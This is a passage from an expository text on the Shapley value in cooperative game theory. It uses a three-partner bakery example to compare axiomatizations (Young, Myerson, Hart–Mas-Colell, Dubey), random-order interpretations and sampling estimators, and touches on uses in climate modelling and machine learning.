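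This is enough because the group contains every piece the proof uses. Subtracting the subgames of A alone and C alone from the subgame of A and C leaves a game that pays 12 when both are present and nothing otherwise, which is 12u_AC. Similarly, −6u_ABC is the whole bakery game minus the subgames of the three pairs plus those of the three single players. These are the same alternating sums that give the dividends, with subgames in place of worths.

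Neyman's result weakens the complaint that linearity ties the bakery to unrelated businesses. It does less to answer Luce and Raiffa's objection about the job and the prize, because C still receives 4 from the dividends of the combined game.

The additive group also contains odd games such as −6u_ABC, which describes a business that nobody would run, since its only effect is to lose 6 when A, B and C are all present. A critic can refuse to take a view on how to divide such a loss, and the theorem gives no reason to take one.

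### What another axiom would prove

No two of the bakery partners are interchangeable, so symmetry doesn't directly restrict how they divide the 36. It matters only in the separate pieces, such as −6u_ABC, where all three are interchangeable. The partners might ask B and C to bear 3 each of the −6, because the overlap is between B's shop and C's van. A would then get 24, B 9 and C 3. The proof excludes this division because it treats the three players alike in −6u_ABC, but someone who knows where the −6 came from may not find that a good reason to make A bear part of it.

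A similar proof can support a very different rule. A player is a spoiler if every coalition containing that player is worth zero. Suppose we keep efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but replace the null-player axiom with the requirement that spoilers get nothing. We can then break the game into pieces in which only one coalition has a nonzero worth. In each piece, everyone outside that coalition is a spoiler and gets 0, while its members are interchangeable and get equal shares. If the coalition is smaller than the grand coalition, the total to divide is zero, so its members get 0 too. Adding the pieces together leaves only the grand coalition's worth, divided equally among all the players.

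The equal split is therefore the only rule that satisfies these axioms, and the argument is as rigorous as Shapley's. The partners have to decide whether someone who adds nothing should get nothing, or only someone who makes every group they join worth nothing. In the bakery, that choice determines whether A gets 22 or 12.

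## Reaching the same division without linearity

Someone who doubts linearity may still have good reasons to pay the bakery partners 22, 10 and 4. Some of the other axioms that lead to the Shapley value are real alternatives to linearity, while others reintroduce it in another form.

### Paying players only for what they add

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, replaced linearity and the null-player axiom with a condition called strong monotonicity. If a game changes so that a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the player's payment must not fall. Young proved that only the Shapley value satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry.

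The proof uses only a weaker condition, which game theorists call marginality. A player who makes the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same payment in both:

if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(w).

With this condition, the partners can find their payments by comparing the bakery with two imaginary businesses:

| Who works together | Real bakery | Three bakers | One baker, two vans |
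|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A and B | 30 | 36 | 24 |
| A and C | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| B and C | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 36 | 66 | 30 |

A makes 12 alone, adds 24 to either B or C, and adds 30 to the two of them together. A adds the same amounts in the business with three bakers. Those bakers are interchangeable, so each gets 22 of the 66. By marginality, A also gets 22 in the real bakery.

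In the last column, B has swapped the coffee shop for a van like C's. A's contributions are unchanged, so A still gets 22, and the two van owners split the remaining 8 equally, getting 4 each. C adds 12 when joining A, 6 when joining A and B, and nothing otherwise, just as in the real bakery. C therefore also gets 4 in the real bakery, which leaves 10 for B.

*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) proves the general theorem with chains of games like these. Each step keeps one player's contributions fixed and makes one more player interchangeable with the others, until all the players are interchangeable.

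Another proof uses induction on the number of nonzero dividends. If there are none, every coalition is worth zero, so symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A null player in any other game makes the same contributions as in the all-zero game, so null players always get zero.

Now take a game with k nonzero dividends, and assume that the theorem holds for every game with fewer. There are two kinds of player to consider:

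1. Some coalition with a nonzero dividend leaves player i out. Delete that dividend from the game. Player i's contributions stay the same, because they depend only on the dividends of coalitions that include i. By marginality, i's payment also stays the same. The new game has only k − 1 nonzero dividends, so this payment is i's Shapley value.
2. Player i belongs to every coalition with a nonzero dividend. If several players do, a coalition that lacks any of them is worth nothing, so they are interchangeable and get equal payments. We already know what everyone else gets, and efficiency gives the total left for these players. The Shapley value also splits that total equally among them, so the payments agree.

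This induction can pass through odd games like −6u_ABC, which a critic may refuse to judge. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, avoids the problem by starting from a symmetric game and subtracting multiples of unanimity games from it. For the bakery, the symmetric game is the business with three bakers:

v = (three bakers) − 6u_B − 12u_C − 12u_BC.

Every intermediate game is the bakery game plus positive multiples of unanimity games, so it is superadditive if the bakery game is. Then the partners never have to consider a joint business that would earn less than they could earn separately.

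Pintér shows that Young's axioms also determine the Shapley value on several smaller classes, including convex games and games in which every extra player raises a coalition's worth. Shapley's original axioms don't determine it on the second class, where no player is null, so the null-player axiom never applies.

### What marginality rules out

Young thought the condition seemed only slightly stronger than the null-player axiom, and much weaker than the null-player axiom and linearity combined. It rules out an equal split. Suppose A's oven costs 9 more a year, so every coalition that includes A makes 9 less. B and C contribute as much as before, and the Shapley value still pays them 10 and 4, while A's share falls to 13. An equal split would cut everyone's share from 12 to 9. Young recommended the Shapley value for sharing costs that keep changing, where this protection matters. *Coalitional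 Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) adds that strong monotonicity discourages players from deliberately underperforming, since nobody can earn more by contributing less.

Marginality doesn't imply additivity. For example, paying each player his or her largest marginal contribution satisfies marginality and symmetry but isn't additive. It isn't efficient either, since it would pay the bakery partners 30, 18 and 12. Additivity follows only when efficiency, symmetry and marginality hold together, which Hart calls surprising. The proof needs symmetry because paying players their marginal contributions in a fixed order satisfies efficiency and marginality but not symmetry.

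Marginality is also where Young's axioms conflict with Luce and Raiffa's objection. In the earlier example, any two of A, B and C can take a prize of 12, and A and B can also earn 12 from a job. With or without the job, C adds 12 to A, 12 to B and nothing to A and B together, so under marginality C gets 4 in both cases. C's payment cannot depend on what A and B can do without C, so anyone who expects the job to lead A and B to work together and exclude C has to reject marginality.

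### When a partner leaves

Myerson (1980), in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, asks what the players do for each other. Under balanced contributions, player i loses as much when j leaves as j loses when i leaves:

φᵢ(N) − φᵢ(N without j) = φⱼ(N) − φⱼ(N without i).

Here φᵢ(N without j) is what i would get in the game among the remaining players. The Shapley value gives these payments in the bakery:

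| Who leaves | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| A | | 6 | 0 |
| B | 18 | | 6 |
| C | 18 | 12 | |

A's share falls from 22 to 18 without B, and B's falls from 10 to 6 without A, so each loses 4. A and C would also each lose 4 if the other left. B and C would each gain 2 if the other left, because the coffee shop takes some of the van's customers.

When one of two players leaves, the other loses its share of every dividend that involves them both. The two players' shares of each such dividend are equal, so each loses the same amount when the other leaves.

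Balanced contributions and efficiency are enough to determine the Shapley value. To see this for A, call A's payment x. A gains x − 18 from B's presence and x − 18 from C's. B and C must gain the same total from A's presence. Together they get 36 − x with A and 6 without, so

2(x − 18) = (36 − x) − 6,

which gives x = 22. The same calculation works for any number of players, once we know the payments in all games with one player fewer. For three players, it makes A's payment the average of three amounts: 18 without B, 18 without C, and A's marginal contribution of 30 to the other two. A received the same three amounts in Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure, depending on who proposed.

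Myerson's own model is about meetings, called conferences. Players can cooperate fully if a chain of conferences connects them, and a division is fair if cancelling any one conference lowers all its members' payoffs by the same amount. Myerson proves that there is exactly one fair rule and that it has balanced contributions. If money is transferable and everyone can meet everyone else, this rule gives the Shapley value.

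The division can differ from the Shapley value when some people refuse to meet. Suppose that A and B stop speaking to each other but both still talk to C, who passes on their messages. All three can still make 36, but A and B can no longer work together without C. If C stopped talking to A, A would make 12 alone and C would get nothing from working with B, so fairness requires A to get 12 more than C. If C stopped talking to B, B would make 6 alone and C would get 6 from working with A, so B and C must get equal payments. The result is A 20, B 8 and C 8. A and B each get 2 less than before the quarrel, and C gets twice as much.

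### Why should the gains be equal?

Myerson's rule is based on the principle that two people should gain equally from working together. Many people find this fair, and Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, consider it easier to defend ethically than additivity. Another reasonable choice is Béal and colleagues' requirement that each player's gain from the other be proportional to what the player could earn alone. In the two-person coffee shop, this gives A a gain of 8 and B a gain of 4, whereas equal gains would be 6 each.

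Proportional gains and efficiency lead to the proportional Shapley value, which isn't linear. Balanced contributions produce linearity because they require equal gains, so the equations for the payments contain only sums and differences, with the same coefficients in every game. If one set of payments solves the equations for the bakery and another solves those for the market stall, their sum solves the equations for the combined business. With proportional gains, the coefficients depend on the solo worths, so adding the solutions no longer works.

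Someone can accept equal gains without thinking about sums of games, so Myerson's argument still has independent force. But it also gives C 4 in the game with the job and the prize. If C got nothing there, A's presence would reduce C's payoff by 6, since B and C would split the prize if A left, while A would get 12 with or without C. Balanced contributions rule this out, but someone who expects A and B to stick together may think C will get nothing.

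Casajus and colleagues extend Myerson's theorem to games with externalities between coalitions, and find that balanced contributions and efficiency lead to the averaging method of Macho-Stadler and colleagues. To apply balanced contributions, they have to decide what a coalition is worth after a player leaves the game, so they assume that player is equally likely to stay alone or to join any one of the players outside the coalition.

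### One number for each game

Paying every partner his or her marginal contribution to the bakery's profit would cost 48, but the profit is only 36. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, keep the principle of paying marginal contributions and change what the players contribute to. They assign each game a single number, the potential P, and pay each player the amount by which P would fall if the player left. The potential of a game without players is zero, and the payments must always add up to the worth of the grand coalition:

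Σ [P(N) − P(N without i)] = v(N), summing over all the players i.

This condition determines P completely. Rearranging it gives

P(N) = [v(N) + Σ P(N without i)] / n,

so we can calculate the potential of every coalition from the potentials of smaller ones:

| Players | Calculation | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (30 + 12 + 6)/2 | 24 |
| A and C | (24 + 12 + 0)/2 | 18 |
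| B and C | (6 + 6 + 0)/2 | 6 |
| A, B and C | (36 + 24 + 18 + 6)/3 | 28 |

The potential is 28 with all three partners, 6 without A, 18 without B and 24 without C. The payments are therefore 28 − 6 = 22 to A, 28 − 18 = 10 to B and 28 − 24 = 4 to C.

They match the Shapley value because the potential is the sum of all the dividends, each divided by the number of players in its coalition:

P(N) = Σ Δ(T)/|T|, summing over every coalition T.

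In the bakery this sum is 12 + 6 + 6 + 6 − 2 = 28. When a player leaves, every term involving that player drops out of the sum, so P falls by the player's Shapley value. Adding these decreases over all players counts each Δ(T)/|T| once for every member of T, so the total is the sum of the full dividends, which is v(N).

The partners can also find the potential without the dividends. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) writes it as a weighted sum of the worths, with the same weights as the Shapley value formula. In the bakery, this gives 18/3 + 60/6 + 36/3 = 28.

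The 28 is the expected total profit if the partners form groups at random in a particular way. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024) use this interpretation to extend the potential to games with externalities. The players arrive one by one, and each newcomer is equally likely to start a new group or to follow any one of the earlier arrivals into that person's group. With three partners, all of them end up together with probability 1/3. The other four groupings have probability 1/6 each:

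| Groups | Probability | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 1/3 | 36 |
| A and B together, C alone | 1/6 | 30 |
| A and C together, B alone | 1/6 | 30 |
| B and C together, A alone | 1/6 | 18 |
| Everyone alone | 1/6 | 18 |

The average is 28. This makes the potential easier to understand, but the partners still have little reason to base their payments on it, since they don't plan to form groups at random.

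The potential has the advantage of using only the worths in the bakery table. As Hart points out, the usual axioms relate the game to many others, while the condition on the potential applies only to the game and its subgames.

However, the potential is not independent of Myerson's argument. If each payment is a fall in P, then A's loss when B leaves is

P(ABC) − P(BC) − P(AC) + P(C) = 28 − 6 − 18 + 0 = 4.

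Swapping A and B leaves this expression the same, so B's loss when A leaves is also 4. Any rule based on a potential therefore has balanced contributions, so anyone who rejects equal gains has to reject the potential too. Conversely, any rule with balanced contributions is based on a potential. Hart (1994) notes in *The Harsanyi Value* that using one number for all the players amounts to comparing their utilities, as does Myerson's requirement of equal gains.

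### Paying one partner and dividing the rest

Suppose that C takes the 4 and leaves, but the van stays behind. A and B now have 32 to divide. A rule is consistent if applying it to the remaining players' problem always gives them the same amounts as before, which here are 22 for A and 10 for B. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the Shapley value is consistent.

To run the test, we have to decide how much A and B would each have if they used the van without the other. In Hart and Mas-Colell's version, a coalition that uses the van pays C what the rule would give C in a business made up of that coalition and C. A would make 24 and pay C 6, leaving 18. B would make 6 and pay C nothing. Together, A and B would make 36 and pay C 4, leaving 32. That is 8 more than the 18 and 6 they would have separately, and they split the 8 equally. This gives A 22 and B 10, as before.

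Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that the Shapley value is the only consistent rule under which two players always split the gain from cooperation equally. So anyone who accepts this kind of consistency and the equal split for two players must accept the Shapley value for any number of players.

The proof leads back to balanced contributions. In the reduced game, A's solo worth of 18 and B's solo worth of 6 are their Shapley values when each is in business with C alone. Splitting the gain equally keeps A 12 ahead of B. Balanced contributions give the same difference, because A gets 18 without B and B gets 6 without A.

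Sobolev had used a different test in 1975. As Casajus and colleagues describe it, the departing player joins one of the remaining players at random, and whoever gets the departing player pays them their final amount from the original game. A has an even chance of getting the van, so A's solo worth is the average of 24 − 4 with the van and 12 without it, which is 16. B's is the average of 6 − 4 and 6, which is 4. Splitting the remaining 12 equally again gives A 22 and B 10.

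But another test that looks just as reasonable gives a different answer. Morton Davis and Michael Maschler proposed in 1965 that each coalition should be free to use the departing player or not, at that player's final price. With C's price at 4, A would use the van and make 20, while B would do without it and make 6. An equal split of the remaining 6 gives A 23 and B 9, so the Shapley value fails this test. A rule called the prenucleolus passes it. Consistency is useful because partners don't have to renegotiate each time one of them is paid, but whether it favours the Shapley value depends on how we describe the partners' alternatives.

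### Sharing a runway

Dubey's argument starts from shared facilities, and the best-known example is an airport. *Airport Problems* (2014) describes each airline by the cost of the runway it needs. A runway long enough for one airline also serves every airline with smaller needs, so a coalition's cost is the cost of the longest runway any member needs.

Suppose three airlines need runways costing 6, 9 and 12. The airport builds the longest one. All three airlines use the first section, which costs 6, and pay 2 each. The second and third airlines use the next section, which costs 3, and pay 1.5 each. Only the third airline uses the last section, so it pays the whole 3.

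| Section | Cost | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by all three | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Used by airlines 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Used by airline 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that this rule, already proposed for landing charges, gives exactly the Shapley value. The rule is also much easier to use than the dividends, all seven of which are nonzero: 6, 9 and 12 for the single airlines, −6, −6 and −9 for the pairs, and 6 for all three.

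The airport example also shows why marginality is appealing. If the third airline buys larger planes and needs a runway costing 20, its share rises to 14.5 and the others still pay 2 and 3.5. If the airlines instead paid in proportion to the cost of the runway each needs, the first airline's share would rise from about 2.67 to 3.43, even though it does not need the extra length.

### Turning any game into facilities

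Dubey extends the runway rule to every game with transferable utility by allowing facilities with negative costs. A coalition's worth is the total cost, or profit, of the facilities that at least one of its members uses.

To find the facilities in the bakery, start with what the business would lose if people left. If A leaves, profits fall by 30, so A has a facility worth 30 that nobody else uses. B has one worth 12 and C has one worth 6. If both A and B left, C would make nothing and the loss would be 36. Their own facilities already account for 42, so a facility shared by A and B must be worth −6. Continuing in this way is the same as calculating dividends, but with the losses in place of the worths:

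| Members or users | Dividend | Facility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 6 |
| A and B | 12 | −6 |
| A and C | 12 | −6 |
| B and C | 0 | 6 |
| A, B and C | −6 | −6 |
| Total | 36 | 36 |

A coalition receives a dividend only if it includes all the players listed for that dividend, but it receives a facility's worth if it includes any of that facility's users. When A works alone, the only dividend that counts is A's own 12. Counted by facilities instead, all four that A uses are included, and their worths sum to 30 − 6 − 6 − 6 = 12.

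Splitting each facility equally among its users gives 30 − 3 − 3 − 2 = 22 to A, 12 − 3 + 3 − 2 = 10 to B and 6 − 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 to C. Dubey proves that a game's list of facilities is unique, except that a facility can be divided into several with the same users, which doesn't change the payments.

### Does Dubey avoid additivity?

Dubey's proof that the equal split always gives the Shapley value uses additivity directly. It treats each facility as a separate game, finds that game's Shapley value and adds the results. One could avoid this step by defining the payments as equal shares of the facilities, but the definition would still rely on additivity. Dubey's principle of decentralization requires the partners to divide each facility without considering the others, and they then add up their shares. Someone who thinks a job can affect the division of a prize will ask why the facilities should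 be divided separately.

At the airport, there is a good reason to divide the cost of each section of runway separately. The last section has a known cost and known users, and what happens elsewhere at the airport seems irrelevant to who should pay for it. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* (Dubey, 1982) shows that only the Shapley value satisfies a list of natural properties for dividing runway costs. In the bakery, though, the facility worth −6 that A and B share is imaginary, so the partners have no such reason to divide it separately.

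Dubey doesn't know whether a different imaginary arrangement could make another division look obvious. One candidate gives each coalition its own safe, which holds the coalition's worth and opens only if exactly its members are present. When all three partners are present, they can open only the safe with 36 in it, and splitting the 36 equally would seem natural. The safes reproduce every worth in the game as accurately as the facilities do, but they lead to the equal split, as the axiom about spoilers did.

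## How orderings of the players give the same numbers

Textbooks usually introduce the Shapley value by imagining that the players enter a room one at a time in random order. Each newcomer receives what he or she adds to the worth of the group inside, and a player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orderings. This always gives the same result as splitting each dividend equally among the members of its coalition, because the dividend goes to whichever member arrives last, and each member is last equally often.

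### The last to arrive takes the dividend

Suppose that the players in S are already in the room and i joins them. A coalition's worth is the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions inside it, and every coalition inside S is also inside S ∪ {i}. Subtracting v(S) from v(S ∪ {i}) therefore leaves only the dividends of coalitions that contain i:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = Σ Δ(T), summing over every T inside S ∪ {i} that contains i.

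Player i completes a coalition on arrival if all its other members are already in the room. Each coalition is completed exactly once, by its last member to arrive, who receives its whole dividend.

We still need to count how often each member of T is the last of T to arrive. If i is last in an ordering, swapping i with another member j gives an ordering in which j is last. Swapping them again restores the original ordering, so i and j are last in equally many orderings. This holds for any two members of T, so each is last in n!/|T| of the n! orderings. The positions of the players outside T don't affect this result.

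If all orderings are equally likely, each member of T therefore receives Δ(T) with probability 1/|T|, so the member's expected amount is Δ(T)/|T|. Adding these amounts over all the coalitions that contain i gives the equal-dividend formula. Expected amounts can be added even though being last in one coalition is not independent of being last in another. For example, whoever is last among A, B and C is also last in two of the pairs.

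Climate scientists found the same agreement without knowing its source. In 2021 Daniel Lunt and colleagues compared ways of attributing a change in a climate model's output to factors such as carbon dioxide and ice sheets. One method averages each factor's effect over every order in which a modeller could switch the factors on. Another calculates an interaction term for each set of factors and divides it equally among the factors in that set. Lunt and colleagues showed that the two methods agree for up to four factors and conjectured that they agree for any number. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, recognised the interaction terms as Harsanyi dividends, so the conjecture follows from the two steps above.

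### All six orderings

The three bakery partners can arrive in six orders. Each cell below lists the dividends of the groups that a partner completes on arrival, starting with the partner's own dividend and ending with the dividend of all three if that partner comes last.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 0 + 12 + 0 − 6 = 6 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 6 + 12 + 0 − 6 = 12 | 0 + 12 = 12 |
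| B, A, C | 12 + 12 = 24 | 6 | 0 + 12 + 0 − 6 = 6 |
| B, C, A | 12 + 12 + 12 − 6 = 30 | 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 + 12 = 24 | 6 + 12 + 0 − 6 = 12 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 + 12 + 12 − 6 = 30 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 |
| Average | 22 | 10 | 4 |

In the order B, C, A, for example, A completes four coalitions: A alone, A and B, A and C, and all three. The −6 goes to each partner in two of the six orderings, which lowers each partner's average by 2. The 12 that belongs to A and B goes to A in three orderings and to B in the other three.

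The table also gives a quick proof of the formula with marginal contributions. If S has s members, including i, then the other s − 1 members can arrive before i in any order, and the n − s players outside S can arrive after i in any order. So i arrives just after the rest of S in (s − 1)!(n − s)! orderings, and dividing by n! gives the weight obtained earlier from the integral. In the table, A arrives first in two of the six orderings, second after B in one, second after C in one, and last in two.

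A player's Shapley value is the average, over all orderings of the players, of the sum of the dividends that the player completes in each ordering. For A these sums are 12, 12, 24, 30, 24 and 30, and their average is 22. People sometimes loosely call the Shapley value a player's average dividend, which is wrong. The dividends of the four coalitions containing A are 12, 12, 12 and −6, and their average is 7.5.

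### How groups really form

Shapley's 1953 paper describes a bargaining procedure in which the players join in an order drawn by lot and each is promised his or her marginal contribution. If the bakery partners did this, A's expected payoff before the draw would be 22, and the actual payoff would be between 12 and 30, depending on the order.

Groups don't have to form one player at a time for the calculation to apply, and most don't. The bakery partners, for example, start together. The order B, C, A includes a stage where B and C run a coffee shop with an idle van, which nobody would choose to set up. The calculation uses what that pair would be worth, even if the pair never exists.

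We also can't infer random arrivals from payments that match the Shapley value, because other procedures give the same payments. Dehez describes one without arrivals. It draws a size from 1 to n at random, then pays each player their marginal contribution to a coalition of that size, drawn at random from those that include the player. For A, the average contribution is 12 at size one, 24 at size two and 30 at size three, and the average of these is 22.

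With four or more players, averaging over orderings can give the Shapley value in every game even if the orderings are not equally likely. *Beyond Shapley Values* states that only equal probabilities give it, which is true for three players but not for more. With four players, we can average over just the 12 orderings that can be reached from A, B, C, D by an even number of swaps. For any given player, at least two of the other three arrive on the same side, either both before or both after. Swapping those two turns an even ordering into an odd one without changing the coalition that the given player joins, so the player's contribution stays the same. Every contribution therefore appears equally often in the even and odd orderings. With three players, the one in the middle has only one player on each side, so no such swap is possible.

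The lecture slides *Shapley* (Casajus, 2012) define the value as the average over all orders and add the note "average productivity = fair???". The question marks are reasonable, because treating all orderings alike is the symmetry axiom in another form. Averaging over orderings therefore adds no new argument for anyone who rejects that axiom.

### When some orderings are more likely

Suppose that A and B found the bakery together and C always joins later. The only possible orderings are then A, B, C and B, A, C. If they are equally likely, the average payments are 18 for A, 12 for B and 6 for C. C receives the whole dividend of A and C, and bears the whole −6.

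We can assign any probabilities to the orderings, as long as they add up to 1. A player's share of a coalition's dividend is then the probability of arriving last among its members:

φᵢ(v) = Σ Δ(T) × P(i arrives last in T), summing over every coalition T that contains i.

Rules of this kind are called random-order values. They satisfy linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom, as *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) notes for a wider class of games. However, they may give interchangeable players different amounts. A player who arrives late gets more when the dividends are positive and less when they are negative.

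Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, started from a broader class of rules, which pay each player a weighted average of his or her marginal contributions. The weights can differ between players but cannot depend on the game. The Banzhaf value belongs to this class. Weber proved that if the payments under such a rule always add up to v(N), the weights come from some probability distribution over orderings of the players.

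Unequal probabilities are useful when some orderings make more sense than others. *Beyond Shapley Values* mentions a method that adjusts the probabilities to reflect what is known about cause and effect. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives some players priority over others and estimates each player's share by drawing orderings from the resulting distribution. Weighted versions of the Shapley value also come from unequal probabilities.

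### Shares that no ordering can produce

Every distribution over orderings gives a set of dividend shares, but some possible shares come from no distribution. Suppose the partners agree to give the whole dividend of A and B to A, that of B and C to B, and that of A and C to C. If these shares came from orderings, A would always arrive after B, B after C, and C after A. These conditions form a cycle, so at most two of them can hold in any ordering. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, but the agreement requires a total of 3.

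If the partners also split the −6 equally, A gets 12 + 12 − 2 = 22, B gets 6 − 2 = 4 and C gets 12 − 2 = 10. The payments add up to 36, but B adds at least 6 in each of the six orderings, so no average of B's contributions can be as low as 4.

For three players there is a simple test. A player who arrives last among all three is also last in both of his or her pairs, so nobody's share of the three-way dividend can exceed his or her share of either pair's dividend. When the shares pass this test, we can read off the probability of each ordering:

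P(i, j, k) = j's share of the dividend of i and j − j's share of the three-way dividend.

With equal shares, this is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. In the cycle, each partner gets nothing from one of his or her pairs, so each would also have to get nothing from the three-way dividend, which would then go to no one. With more players the test has to be stricter, and Dehez credits the mathematician Valery Vasil'ev with a condition that is strong enough.

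Shares that fail the test can lower a player's payment when that player contributes more. Suppose that A and B become worth 33 together instead of 30, and nothing else in the table changes. B now adds 3 more when joining A and the same as before when joining any other group. The dividend of A and B rises to 15, all of which goes to A, and the three-way dividend falls to −9, so each player's share of it is −3. B's payment drops from 4 to 3. This violates Young's strong monotonicity, and it cannot happen under any random-order value, because each player's payment is then an average of their own contributions.

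### Estimating the value from a sample

With 20 players there are 20! orderings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many to go through. Instead, we can draw a sample of orderings at random, let the players join in each order, and record what each one adds. The average of a player's recorded contributions is an estimate of that player's Shapley value. Jansma reports that Irwin Mann and Shapley first used this method in 1960, to estimate voting power in the American electoral college.

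Each ordering gives a contribution for every player, and these contributions add up to v(N). The estimates from a sample of orderings therefore also add up to v(N), however small the sample. Null players get an estimate of exactly zero, but interchangeable players usually get slightly different estimates.

Hoeffding's inequality tells us how many orderings are enough. Let r be the difference between a player's largest and smallest possible contributions. After M independent orderings, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most

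2 exp(−2Mε²/r²).

To keep this probability below δ, we need

M ≥ (r²/2ε²) × ln(2/δ).

If contributions lie in a range of 1 and we want an error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 18,445 orderings, regardless of the number of players. But that guarantee covers only one player at a time. For all 20 estimates to be that accurate at once, we replace 2/δ with 40/δ and need 33,424 orderings. We still use the same orderings for every player.

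Sampling saves less work than the comparison with 20! implies, because the Shapley value can be calculated exactly without listing orderings. The exact calculation needs about 1.05 million worths, one for each coalition. Each sampled ordering passes through 19 coalitions between the empty one and the grand coalition, so 18,445 orderings can require up to 350,457 worths, about a third of the total. Sampling saves far more work in larger groups. With 30 players, the same number of orderings needs at most 534,907 worths, out of more than a billion.

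Hoeffding's bound covers the worst case, and real games often need fewer orderings. If a player's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 385 orderings are enough by the usual normal approximation. But we have to estimate the standard deviation from the same sample, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose 20 players produce 1 together and any smaller group produces 0. Each player then contributes 1 when arriving last and 0 otherwise. In a sample of 30 orderings, a given player has about a 21 per cent chance of never arriving last. That player's estimated value would then be 0, with an estimated error of 0, although the true value is 0.05.

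Sampling also gives only the payments. The partners could learn from it that B should get about 10, but they would need the dividends to learn that the bakery loses 6 to an overlap between the shop and the van.

### Pairing each ordering with its reverse

A simple way to improve the estimates is to follow each sampled ordering with its reverse. In any pair of players, one arrives last in the original and the other arrives last in the reverse, so each gets exactly half of the pair's dividend on average. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that if no dividend involves more than two players, a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley value. The manual for a popular software package had already stated this, but they could find no published proof.

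In the bakery, the ordering A, B, C and its reverse give average payments of 21 to A, 12 to B and 3 to C. These differ from the Shapley values by −1, 2 and −1 because A and C each bear half of the three-player dividend of −6 and B bears none, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally. The errors cancel when all three reversed pairs are averaged. A's averages from the three pairs are 21, 21 and 24, and they vary much less than A's payments in single orderings, which run from 12 to 30.

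Reversing an ordering doesn't always reduce the error. When any two of three people can take a prize of 12, the second to arrive contributes the whole 12. The same person is second in the reverse ordering, so using it takes extra work and adds no information. Jansma's general condition is that reversing reduces the error for a player only if the player's contributions in an ordering and its reverse are negatively correlated.

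Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain that pairing each ordering with its reverse removes part of the game. Any game is the sum of an even part, in which each coalition is worth the same as its complement (everyone outside it), and an odd part, in which each coalition's worth is the negative of its complement's. When i joins S in an ordering, i joins the complement of S ∪ {i} in the reverse. In the even part these two contributions cancel, so that part adds nothing to the Shapley value. For example, if A alone were worth 3 more, and B and C together were also worth 3 more, the partners would still get 22, 10 and 4.

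Jansma tested both kinds of sampling on a simplified climate model with 14 factors, few enough to check the estimates against all 16,384 combinations. The amount to divide was 141.3 degree-years, a measure of how far and for how long warming exceeds 2°C by 2100. Carbon dioxide's share was 126.8 degree-years and methane's was 17.5.

| Sampling | Orderings | Typical number of model runs | Typical largest error |
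|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 292 | 4.76 |
| In reversed pairs | 50 | 546 | 0.52 |
| Independent | 10,000 | 15,956 | 0.25 |
| In reversed pairs | 10,000 | 15,956 | 0.04 |

Doubling the number of independent orderings would have reduced the first error only to about 3.4, so most of the improvement in the second row comes from the reversal. The last two rows show that sampling can save few runs when there are few factors. With only 14 factors, 10,000 orderings include nearly every combination, so Jansma avoided only 2.6 per cent of the 16,384 runs that give the exact answer.

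### When an estimate is good enough

Whether a sample of orderings is large enough depends on how the numbers will be used. Some researchers use the Shapley value to measure how much each training example improves a machine-learning model. The players are the examples, and a coalition's worth is how well a model trained on its members performs. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) compares sampling with an exact algorithm for one type of model. In one test, given the same computing time, two runs of ordering sampling differed on 179 of the 800 highest-ranked examples. Yet sampling did almost as well as the exact values at finding examples with corrupted labels. Paying data suppliers according to such a ranking would be unwise, but it can still be used to decide which data to check first.

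Ties are a harder problem. In *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026), the players are seven sources of data about materials, and two of them have the same Shapley value. A larger sample brings the two estimates closer together, but which one comes out higher is still a matter of chance. The partners in a business would have to decide in advance how large a difference to ignore.

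### Fitting a simpler game

Most of the recent methods no longer rely on orderings alone. They come from machine learning, where the players are often a model's inputs, such as a borrower's age and income, and a coalition's worth is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in the coalition are known. The methods calculate the worths of a sample of coalitions, fit a simpler game to them, and compute that game's Shapley value exactly.

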